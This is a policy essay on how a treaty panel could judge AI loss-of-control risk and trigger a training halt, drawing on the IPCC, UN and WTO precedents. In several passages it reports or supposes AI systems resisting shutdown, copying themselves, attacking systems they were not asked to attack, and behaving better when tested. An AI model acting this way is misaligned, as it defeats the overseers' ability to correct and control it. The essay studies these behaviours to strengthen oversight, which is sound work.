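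Yet the summary opens with the statement that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", and Saudi Arabia did not block it. In 2007 Saudi Arabia and China had tried to soften a much weaker statement, that human emissions had very likely caused most of the observed warming. The IPCC became steadily firmer about the basic science despite line-by-line approval. Governments fought harder, and with more success, over sentences that pointed towards particular policies.

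### The timetable dispute

In the current cycle, governments have been unable to agree even on when the reports should appear. The next "global stocktake" of progress on climate change under the Paris Agreement is due to finish in late 2028, and many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports their argument that a rushed schedule would harm the quality of the science and make it harder for poorer countries to take part. The argument has some merit, since the reports' authors were selected only in August 2025, as Bomzan (2026) notes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

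In March 2026 Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the issue could leave the IPCC without an approved budget, Carbon Brief reported. In October the governments failed to agree on a budget and, for the sixth session in a row, on a timetable. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a serious funding crisis.

The governments met again online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

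Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have probably got it without having to win the argument or dispute any of the climate science. An AI treaty that protected its panel's wording but left the panel's schedule and funding to consensus would be open to the same tactic, so the treaty itself should set both.

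### What governments gain from approving the text

Supporters of line-by-line approval value it mainly because it makes findings hard for governments to disown. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. De Pryck writes that governments are generally expected not to question a statement after approving it, especially in climate negotiations. Campaigners also cite the summaries as evidence in lawsuits against governments and companies. The UN's biodiversity panel has adopted a similar procedure.

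Approval can improve the writing too. Delegates notice when a sentence is vague or assumes too much knowledge, and the authors have to explain it to people who will use it. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on governments.

However, governments that approve a summary do not always support its findings. In October 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that it did not endorse all of the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, all members of the body that had approved the summary line by line, opposed a motion to "welcome" the report.

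Governments' ownership of the finding would matter even more for a halt, because they would have to close data centres in their own countries. A government that had agreed to every word would find it hard to claim afterwards that the panel had misread the evidence. This is the best reason to copy the IPCC, and it would be a strong one if delegates could be relied on not to change the finding's meaning.

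### Editing a finding that would trigger a halt

Suppose that a treaty requires its council to vote on a halt once the panel finds that a model is "likely" to be able to resist shutdown "within 12 months". The panel's draft finding is:

"At least one model now in training is likely to be able to resist shutdown by its developer within 12 months (high confidence)."

The treaty lets governments approve the wording by consensus. In this invented session, delegates make four requests, and each has a reasonable explanation.

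| Request | Reason given | Sentence after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "at least one model now in training" with "some advanced models" | The draft points at one company | "Some advanced models are likely to be able to resist shutdown by their developers within 12 months (high confidence)." |
| Add "without adequate safeguards" | Careful developers deserve credit | "Some advanced models without adequate safeguards are likely to be able to resist shutdown by their developers within 12 months (high confidence)." |
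| Replace "are likely to" with "may, in some circumstances," | Results varied with the wording of the tests | "Some advanced models without adequate safeguards may, in some circumstances, be able to resist shutdown by their developers within 12 months (high confidence)." |
| Move "within 12 months" to a footnote about forecasting methods | Forecasts of this kind are uncertain | "Some advanced models without adequate safeguards may, in some circumstances, be able to resist shutdown by their developers (high confidence)." |

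The final sentence does not meet the treaty's condition, because it no longer describes anything as likely and gives no date. It would have been just as true two years earlier. Any company could also say the sentence did not apply to it, since none believes its own safeguards are inadequate.

These hypothetical requests resemble ones that governments have made at the IPCC. The word "unabated", which Saudi Arabia requested, limited statements about fossil fuels just as "without adequate safeguards" limits this one. The phrase "in some regions and sectors" qualified a statement about solar power, much as "in some circumstances" qualifies the finding here. The deadline in China's request ended up in a table.

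The scientists on the panel would have trouble refusing a government's request to weaken a finding. IPCC authors can reject a change that contradicts the report's underlying chapters, but a weaker statement rarely contradicts the evidence for a stronger one. For example, if a model is likely to resist shutdown, it is also true that some models may resist shutdown. The authors' check therefore keeps false statements out of a summary but does much less to stop governments from weakening or removing important findings.

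Leaving the confidence rating to the scientists, as Lee did in 2023, would not help either. They had high confidence in the original sentence and would have even more in the final one, because it claims so little. A minister who read only the words "high confidence" might think the finding had not been weakened.

### Why a halt raises the stakes

An IPCC summary does not oblige any government to act. If delegates weaken a sentence about solar power, a country can still read the chapters and build solar farms. Even so, delegates argued for three days about how to group countries in a few charts, because the charts might have affected a negotiation. In the invented treaty, the council cannot vote on a halt until the finding meets the condition, so a government that blocks the wording of that finding also prevents the halt.

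Requiring every government to agree on the wording could defeat a voting rule that the parties had spent years negotiating. Suppose the council has 20 members and can order a halt by a two-thirds majority (14 votes). If 16 governments want a halt and 4 do not, the council should order one. But if all 20 must first agree on the wording of the finding, any of the 4 can prevent the vote, so every member has a veto despite the majority rule.

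Unanimous agreement would be hard to reach even if no government had much reason to object. If each of the 20 governments had an independent 5% chance of holding out, the chance that all would agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real governments would not act independently, and the one whose company was training the model would be much more than 5% likely to object. It might consent only when the danger was so obvious that it would have stopped the training without a treaty.

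Governments would also find it easier to veto wording than to veto action. A minister who voted openly against a halt would have to defend that choice at home and abroad, but a delegate could spend days disputing the meaning of "likely" and claim to be improving the science.

### Agreeing on the words in advance

Governments could keep some of the benefits of approving the wording by agreeing on it before the panel makes a finding. The treaty's annex could contain a standard sentence with a blank, such as "The panel estimates that there is a __% chance that a model now in training will be able to resist shutdown by its developer within 12 months." Negotiators could argue over every word for as long as they liked, since they would not yet know whose model the sentence would describe. The panel would later fill in the number, and governments could not change it. The panel would still need to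 write its own sentence for a danger that nobody had foreseen.

Governments should still be able to comment on the panel's reasoning. Most of the changes that Mach and colleagues recorded were made before the plenary, as authors responded to written comments, and these changes improved clarity and rigour the most. The panel could accept comments until a short deadline and publish its replies. Given Crippa and Bayer's results, no member should handle comments from the government of the country where they work. A meeting where delegates could question the scientists would provide some of the benefits of the IPCC's plenaries, provided that the panel made the final decisions on the text, as the International AI Safety Report's writers do.

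A government that disagreed could attach a dissent under its own name. The IPCC's experience suggests that few would do so lightly. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly objected to text on human influence on climate, including wording from a small meeting it had not attended. The head of the delegation told Ben Santer, a lead author, that his job was to serve governments and that he was not there to have an independent opinion. The delegation dropped its objection to one sentence when it learned that Saudi Arabia would be the only country named in a footnote.

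## Setting up assessors who are independent and believed

Governments that give up control of the wording can still influence a finding by choosing the scientists, paying for their work or limiting the evidence they see. Companies can do some of this too. Two international bodies already assess AI without letting governments edit the text, and both have had trouble with these kinds of influence. One produces a report whose chair makes the final decision on its content. The other is a UN panel of 40 experts that first met in March 2026.

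### A report with one person in charge

Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to create a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. His team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

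The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules. The Chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on content and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each country at the summit and one from the UN, comments on drafts and meets at least twice per report. The Chair tries to bring the nominees to a consensus and decides alone if that fails. Nominees who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must not recommend policies.

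A government's nominee can therefore lose an argument without holding up publication. Under these rules, the four requests that weakened the invented finding about shutdown would have failed unless the Chair had agreed with them. But only the nominees have the right to a footnote, so a writer who thought the Chair had understated a danger would have no formal way to record that disagreement. This matters little in a survey of research, but if a finding could stop an industry, people would want to know how many of the scientists agreed with it.

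The 2024 rules applied to the first report and called for a review before any later one. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership, although the Chair keeps ultimate responsibility. If the Chair and most of the writers disagreed, the Chair would decide under the 2024 rules. A treaty would have to specify who decides in that case, which the newer description does not.

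The UK's role is harder to reconcile with independence. Its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition. The other five came from Mila, a Quebec research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that no government or company influenced its content. That may well be true, since most of a secretariat's work is administrative. But under the 2024 rules the secretariat also advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers, and coordinates the edits after the nominees have commented.

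The UK said it would act as host only until governments agreed on a long-term home. When the 2025 edition came out, the UK had confirmed Bengio as Chair only for that year. The rules give the Chair the final say on every sentence, but if the appointment needs renewing every year, the Chair is less secure than those rules suggest.

Governments' nominees comment on the drafts and are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to a list of them in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025 they included Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI and several other serving officials, as well as professors and a senior executive at Sony. An official who has read the drafts and had their comments answered can explain the findings to a minister. This gives governments some of the familiarity with the text that they get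 from the IPCC's plenaries, without the power to change it.

### The missing American nominee

The July 2025 list still included an American, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone. China was among the 29, but the United States was not. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the edition.

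The 2026 edition gives no reason for the absence. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration dislikes international bodies that deal with AI. In the same month, its representative told the UN General Assembly that the new UN panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". But that objection was about the UN. The International AI Safety Report is not part of the UN and regulates nothing, so the administration may have had another reason.

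American scientists still took part. Several of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed the draft. The lack of an American nominee may not have made the science worse, but it makes the report less useful as the basis for a halt, because American officials could more easily dismiss a finding if none of them had seen the drafts. Their response matters because the United States has, by one estimate, 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers.

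### The UN panel and the dispute over its founding

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

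Negotiators disagreed over how much governments should influence the panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions are reasonable. Governments that can guide a panel may distort its findings, but most of the world's AI expertise is in a few rich countries and China, so a panel that no government can guide may neglect other countries' concerns.

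Nearly all governments wanted the panel to be independent of the big technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding such people would remove some of those who know frontier models best, so better appointments will not solve the problem. A treaty could let company employees give evidence to its own panel but not vote on findings.

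Governments could not agree on procedures for the UN panel, so they left the panel to write its own. Its co-chairs and vice-chairs had to start from scratch, whereas at the IPCC member governments decide the procedures, including how to handle conflicts of interest. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, the British representative urged them to settle how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

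The vote exposed other weaknesses. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. Newsday reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank. A promise to serve in a personal capacity does not change who employs a member or what their government could do to them at home.

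Because the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39. A single list protects individual scientists because a hostile government cannot strike out one name. But all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could replace the whole panel at once. If a treaty panel's terms also ended together, governments that disliked its findings would only have to wait. If a third of the terms ended each year instead, they would need two years to replace a majority.

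### What the panel's first report left out

In July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, the panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). Its topics include health, jobs, farming and human rights as well as loss of control. The report warns that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members express "broad consensus" on the report as a whole, but none has to endorse every point.

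Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel had given the public too little information to judge its independence, but did not accuse anyone of capture. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but did not disclose what each gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests.

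They also thought the report had played down disagreements that the panel was supposed to document. Forty experts from many disciplines will disagree, and a statement that the experts broadly agree does not show readers where they differ. The critics also did not see how the panel had corrected for its reliance on evidence from AI developers. The panel warned that companies often test the safety of their own systems, but it relied on evidence from those companies for some of its claims about what AI can do.

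The preliminary report partly addresses the concern that governments might be filtering its content. The panel's members state that they had full discretion over what to include, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance, although the United Nations University managed them. The report gives no similar assurance about money or interests. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat, has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to provide the secretariat.

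Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems. They suspect this reflects the research interests of prominent members. It may, but people with no conflict of interest also disagree about which risks matter most. A treaty panel would mostly avoid this dispute, because the treaty would specify what it had to assess.

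Their proposals would be more useful to a treaty drafter. They want a published method for reaching conclusions, records of the deliberations, and competing views presented with the evidence for each. They also want a committee that can make members with a conflict of interest stand aside, pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular output, and a firm separation between the scientists and the secretariat. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so these criticisms come from a supporter.

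The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. WHO discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a committee reviews them. A halt panel should follow the medicines agency, because its members could have a financial stake in either outcome. A member who owned shares in the company under assessment would lose money from a halt, while one who owned shares in a rival might gain if the halt covered only the assessed company's model.

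### A council that could amend the text

Before the UN panel existed, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, University of Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggested giving governments limited power over the wording of the panel's reports. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would write an annual report. A council of 40 states could amend it, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. States that disagreed could add a footnote. The council would approve the final text by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not.

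Changing a sentence would take two-thirds of the 40 governments, or 27 votes, so no single government could alter one, and any 14 could block a change. This would be much better than a procedure in which one delegation can wear down the rest. However, 14 governments could also prevent the council from approving the report, and 27 could rewrite a finding they disliked against the advice of every expert.

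Which governments those might be depends on how the UN filled the council. The developing countries' bloc includes 134 of the UN's 193 members, or 69%. If the council had the same proportions, the bloc would hold about 28 seats and could pass any amendment it agreed on, even if the other 12 members objected. The United States would be unlikely to accept the bloc having that power over a finding about an American company, and China might not welcome it if the bloc turned against China.

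One safeguard in the proposal may matter more than the voting rule. Separate working groups of experts would publish drafts of their own reports twice a year, before the annual report reached the council. Anyone could then compare what the experts wrote with what the council approved. A treaty could go further and make the experts' published version the one that counts for a halt. Governments could then use amendments to explain the finding to the public, but not to prevent it from taking effect.

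Morse and colleagues argue that letting governments amend the report would encourage them to support it. This is a good argument for an annual survey, which depends on governments paying attention, but a weaker one for a halt, because governments in an assess-only design already vote on activation and do not need a second vote on the wording.

### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and had the final say over its first edition, but on the UN panel he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members. His role in both helps prevent duplication. His team narrowed the report's 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

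The overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel goes beyond one person. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a real danger. Both would overlook it only one time in 25 if their mistakes were independent, but one time in five if they shared all the same assumptions and read the same studies. These two bodies fall somewhere in between, because many of their members are different but they draw on much of the same research.

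Bengio's prominence also makes both bodies easier to attack together. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a company facing a halt would certainly bring up his signature. Signing the letter does not make his assessments wrong, and many scientists with enough expertise to lead such a body have strong views on AI risk. A treaty should require different people to lead its panel and any body that reviews the panel's work, and at least one of these leaders should have no public position on halting AI. The treaty could also give the panel two co-chairs who are known to disagree.

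| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the scientists | Governments nominate authors, and the elected Bureau selects them | The UK commissioned the Chair, who appoints the writers | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text | Authors write it, and governments approve each line of the summary | The Chair and the writers | The panel's members |
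| Who pays | Mainly member governments, through voluntary contributions | The UK government's institute and Mila supply the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| How dissent appears | Governments can record it in a footnote or the minutes | Governments' nominees can ask for a footnote or an appendix | Members state only that they broadly agree |
| How often it reports | One cycle every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with shorter briefs in between |

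### Evidence that nobody has published

All three bodies review existing research. This works for climate science because the important measurements are public and change slowly. But the evidence for a halt might be a few test results for one unreleased model. In the invented case, the 14 runs in which the model copied itself were recorded only in a safety institute's files. A panel that relied on published research might have learned about them months later, or never if the company had treated them as a trade secret.

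Even an annual report can quickly become outdated. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for AI time horizons, but METR's November figure was 3.6 months. The panel can issue briefs between annual reports, but its mandate is to analyse existing research, and it has no right to test a company's model. Its members call the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic".

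A treaty that uses one of these bodies would therefore have to connect it to people who run tests. The panel would also need to read the results in confidence, and showing them to all 40 members would make a leak more likely. A group of five or six members from different countries could read the full file in a secure room, question the testers and report to the rest. At least one should come from a rival of the developer's country, because the rival would otherwise have to take the others' word for what the file contained.

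### Testing from outside and from inside

AI safety institutes and private testing organisations have mostly worked from outside the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, OpenAI reported working with the American and British institutes and with private testers. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it was about to release. OpenAI published their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant.

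Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, a model may do serious harm while only the company is using it, long before release. Second, much of the danger depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo's main example is an incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually examine.

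In September 2026 Amodei promised to let *embedded evaluators* into Anthropic. These are outside experts who work within a company and see roughly what its staff see. He wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began working with six people from METR in October. It gave them company laptops, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it encouraged employees to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

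OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task, and OpenAI gives it the access that task requires. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

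Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators but had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. The limits matter for a finding on loss of control because an evaluator who may examine only one training run can report what happened in it, but cannot tell a treaty panel that nothing worse happened in another. The evaluators also have different audiences. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Those may make the models safer but would not reassure a rival government.

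### Who chooses the testers, and whom they can tell

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside large banks. But a regulator chooses and pays the bank supervisor, and the bank cannot send them away. AI companies chose their own evaluators and let them in voluntarily, so an evaluator who wanted to stay might hesitate to publish something that would embarrass the company, even if nobody there ever asked for a change.

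Safety institutes have the opposite weakness, because they depend on governments that may want to protect their own companies. A treaty could use both kinds of assessor. It could keep a list of qualified teams and assign them to companies at random for two-year terms, and companies could not refuse the team they were given. An institute from another country could then repeat the most important tests. If the two sets of results disagreed, the panel would know where to look more closely.

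Neither kind of tester sets the level of risk at which a company has to act. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed about whether those models had crossed an early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that they already had. METR could publish that view but not make it binding. Under a treaty, governments would set the threshold and the panel would judge whether a model had reached it, so testers would only have to report what they had seen.

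They may not yet have reliable ways to do even that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies can show that a model scores well on behavioural tests, but their training may have taught it to do well on those tests. The more a conclusion depends on an evaluator's judgment, the more other scientists need to see the evidence behind it.

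Their freedom to publish that evidence has grown during 2026, though not steadily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies approved which private information METR could disclose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the entire publication. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that, under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto but kept a right to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

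Contrary to what one might expect, Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, and the heavy redactions described earlier came in METR's November study of AI-driven research. Access probably explains the difference. Jurkovic and his colleagues, who included METR's founder Beth Barnes, had read only a risk report that Anthropic wrote, while the November team had seen much more confidential material. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of independence, since a company has nothing to remove when testers see nothing sensitive.

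The November study also shows how much depends on the exact terms. METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the study, which is much broader than a few narrow categories. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove details that could help other developers move faster. A treaty's supporters should share that concern, because a published shortcut could speed up the training they want to slow down. METR dealt with the restrictions partly by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

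Apollo's terms at OpenAI are more precise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning could take a long time to reach the public.

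These terms mostly concern what evaluators may tell the public, but a treaty panel needs the right to receive all the evidence, including everything the company removes from the published version. The testers in the invented case should be able to send the panel all 200 records on the day they finish, without needing permission from the company or their own government. The panel could then publish its estimate and a list of the evidence it used. Readers would have to trust the panel about the secret evidence, but several people from rival countries would have seen it.

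### A checklist for drafters

The following terms would apply to the panel and, where they fit, to the testers who supply its evidence.

| | What the treaty should require | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Scientific academies propose more candidates than there are seats, and governments choose among them. Terms do not all end together. The panel, rather than the company, assigns testers. | Governments leave seats empty before a difficult finding, or a company keeps getting the same testers. |
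| Dismissal | Members serve one long term. Only judges outside the governments' council can remove them, for misconduct or inability to work. Companies cannot end a tester's assignment. | Members resign without explanation, or lose their jobs at home after an unwelcome finding. |
| Funding | States and developers pay fixed amounts into a common fund several years ahead. Nobody can attach conditions. | Work stops when one payer is late, or testers start selling other services to the companies they test. |
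| Interests | Members and testers publish their shareholdings, grants and outside jobs. A committee decides who must stand aside. Nobody may join a company they assessed for two years afterwards. | Nobody ever stands aside, although many members have ties to the industry. |
| Dissent | The panel publishes each member's estimate and reasons. Writers and testers have the same right to dissent. | The panel is unanimous year after year on questions that divide other researchers. |
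| Right to publish | The panel receives all the evidence. Companies can request removals from the public version only in listed categories, and an outside reviewer settles disputes by a deadline. | Findings appear only after the model is in use, or the published version lacks the evidence that mattered most. |

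## Tying a finding to a halt

A panel's finding has only the effect that the treaty gives it, so a panel could meet every requirement in that checklist and still not stop anything. The clause that links a finding to a halt can be very short. The five invented versions below are ordered from strongest to weakest. In each case, the panel has found that the condition for a halt is met, and the council has 20 member governments.

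| Link | Sample wording | If governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic activation | "The halt takes effect 24 hours after the panel publishes its finding." | Training stops. |
| Presumptive halt | "The halt takes effect seven days after the panel publishes its finding, unless two-thirds of the council's members vote against it." | Training stops after a week. |
| Expert-ordered hold | "The panel may suspend training for up to 30 days, once for each finding. Training may then resume unless two-thirds of the council's members vote for a halt." | Training stops for 30 days and then resumes. |
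| Duty to decide | "The council votes on a halt within 14 days of the finding. Each member publishes its vote and its reasons." | Training continues, but governments have broken the treaty. |
| Advice alone | "The panel sends its finding to the council, which takes it into account." | Training continues. |

The last column is important because it is often easier for a government that dislikes a finding to delay than to vote against it.

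### Automatic activation

The first wording fully adopts the expert-decision design. A measurement can also replace a finding. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls to prevent training runs above a critical amount of compute. An inspector can apply such a limit without judging how dangerous the model is.

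Automatic activation is fast and makes the promise of a halt more credible, but mistakes take effect just as quickly. Suppose the testers discover on the third day of the halt that a faulty program counted some of the bad runs twice. Unless the panel can withdraw its finding, the halt continues on evidence known to be wrong.

Even if a treaty makes a halt automatic, a national regulator has to order data centres to shut down. If the regulator first needs a new law or a minister's signature, the government has a veto in practice. To remove that veto, states would have to pass the necessary laws before the treaty entered into force. Many would refuse to sign, and those that signed would have a strong reason to pressure the panel.

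### A halt unless governments reject it

Under the sample wording for a presumptive halt, 14 of the 20 governments would have to vote against the halt to stop it, so any seven could preserve it.

The best precedent comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which handles disputes between its members over tariffs, subsidies and other trade measures. A panel of normally three people hears each case and writes a report. Before 1995, under an earlier agreement, a report took effect only if every government accepted it, including the one that had lost. Under the WTO's rule, which trade officials call *negative consensus*, members must adopt a report within 60 days of its circulation unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it. Objectors must give written reasons at least ten days before the meeting, but they cannot stop the others from adopting the report. Adoption is almost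 automatic because rejecting a report requires the agreement of the side that won.

The rule is still in force, but governments have found a way around it. Either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Its reports benefit from the same presumption. But appointing its members takes an ordinary consensus, so a single government can block appointments, as the United States has done for years. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), reports that only one member was left by December 2019, too few to hear a case, and none a year later. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the report indefinitely by appealing to the empty body. METI counted 26 of these "appeals into the void" by the end of March 2025.

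The United States made such an appeal itself in 2026. China had brought a case over certain American tax credits, and the panel issued its report on 30 January (South Centre, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026). The United States appealed on 24 February. That same day, according to Kanth (*In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026), it blocked a proposal from 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, for the 95th time. By November the proposal had 132 supporters and had failed 102 times (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

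Governments now use the system much less. Requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute, fell from 105 between 2015 and 2019 to 38 in the next five years, according to METI, though trade politics changed in other ways too. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration among themselves, but the United States has not. A similar arrangement under an AI treaty would achieve little if the country training the dangerous model stayed out.

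The United States complains that the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples. The U.S. trade office, USTR, repeated in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that nobody had addressed its "fundamental concerns". Whatever the merits of the complaint, negative consensus gave the United States no realistic way to overturn a ruling it thought wrong, and blocking appointments was a way to fight back. This is a reason to let a large majority reject an AI finding instead of requiring unanimity, though a country that usually stood alone would still be tempted to disable the panel.

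The presumption therefore has to cover everything a finding depends on. An appeal should not suspend the halt, and the finding should stand if nobody is available to hear the appeal within, say, 14 days. If governments fail to fill a seat on the panel, the outgoing member should stay until they do. The treaty would have to grant that right explicitly, because one of the American complaints was that Appellate Body members kept working on cases after their terms ended. The budget also needs a default, such as last year's amount.

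The number of votes needed to reject a finding also affects how rivals behave. If rejection had to be unanimous, China alone could keep a halt in place after an unconvincing finding about an American model, and the United States could do the same to China. A halt to all frontier training would discourage this, because the country blocking the rejection would have to stop its own companies too. A pause that covered only one model would not restrict the rival's companies, so the finding behind it needs to be easier to reject.

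### A short hold ordered by experts

Under the third link, the panel can stop training for up to a month, and governments decide on any longer halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General a similar power to tighten compute limits for 30 days without a vote. This arrangement is roughly the reverse of the British Treasury's emergency power over the Bank of England, because the experts act first and politicians then have to confirm their decision.

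A mistaken hold does limited damage. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a run can usually resume where it stopped, and the main cost is idle equipment. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, 30 idle days cost $144 million, or less if the company uses the chips to serve its customers in the meantime. An open-ended halt across the industry would cost far more, so a panel might be more willing to order a hold than to trigger such a halt.

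The hold also means that ministers would vote on whether to let a suspect model's training restart, rather than on whether to stop it. After an accident, a vote to allow the restart would be harder to defend than a failure to stop the training in time.

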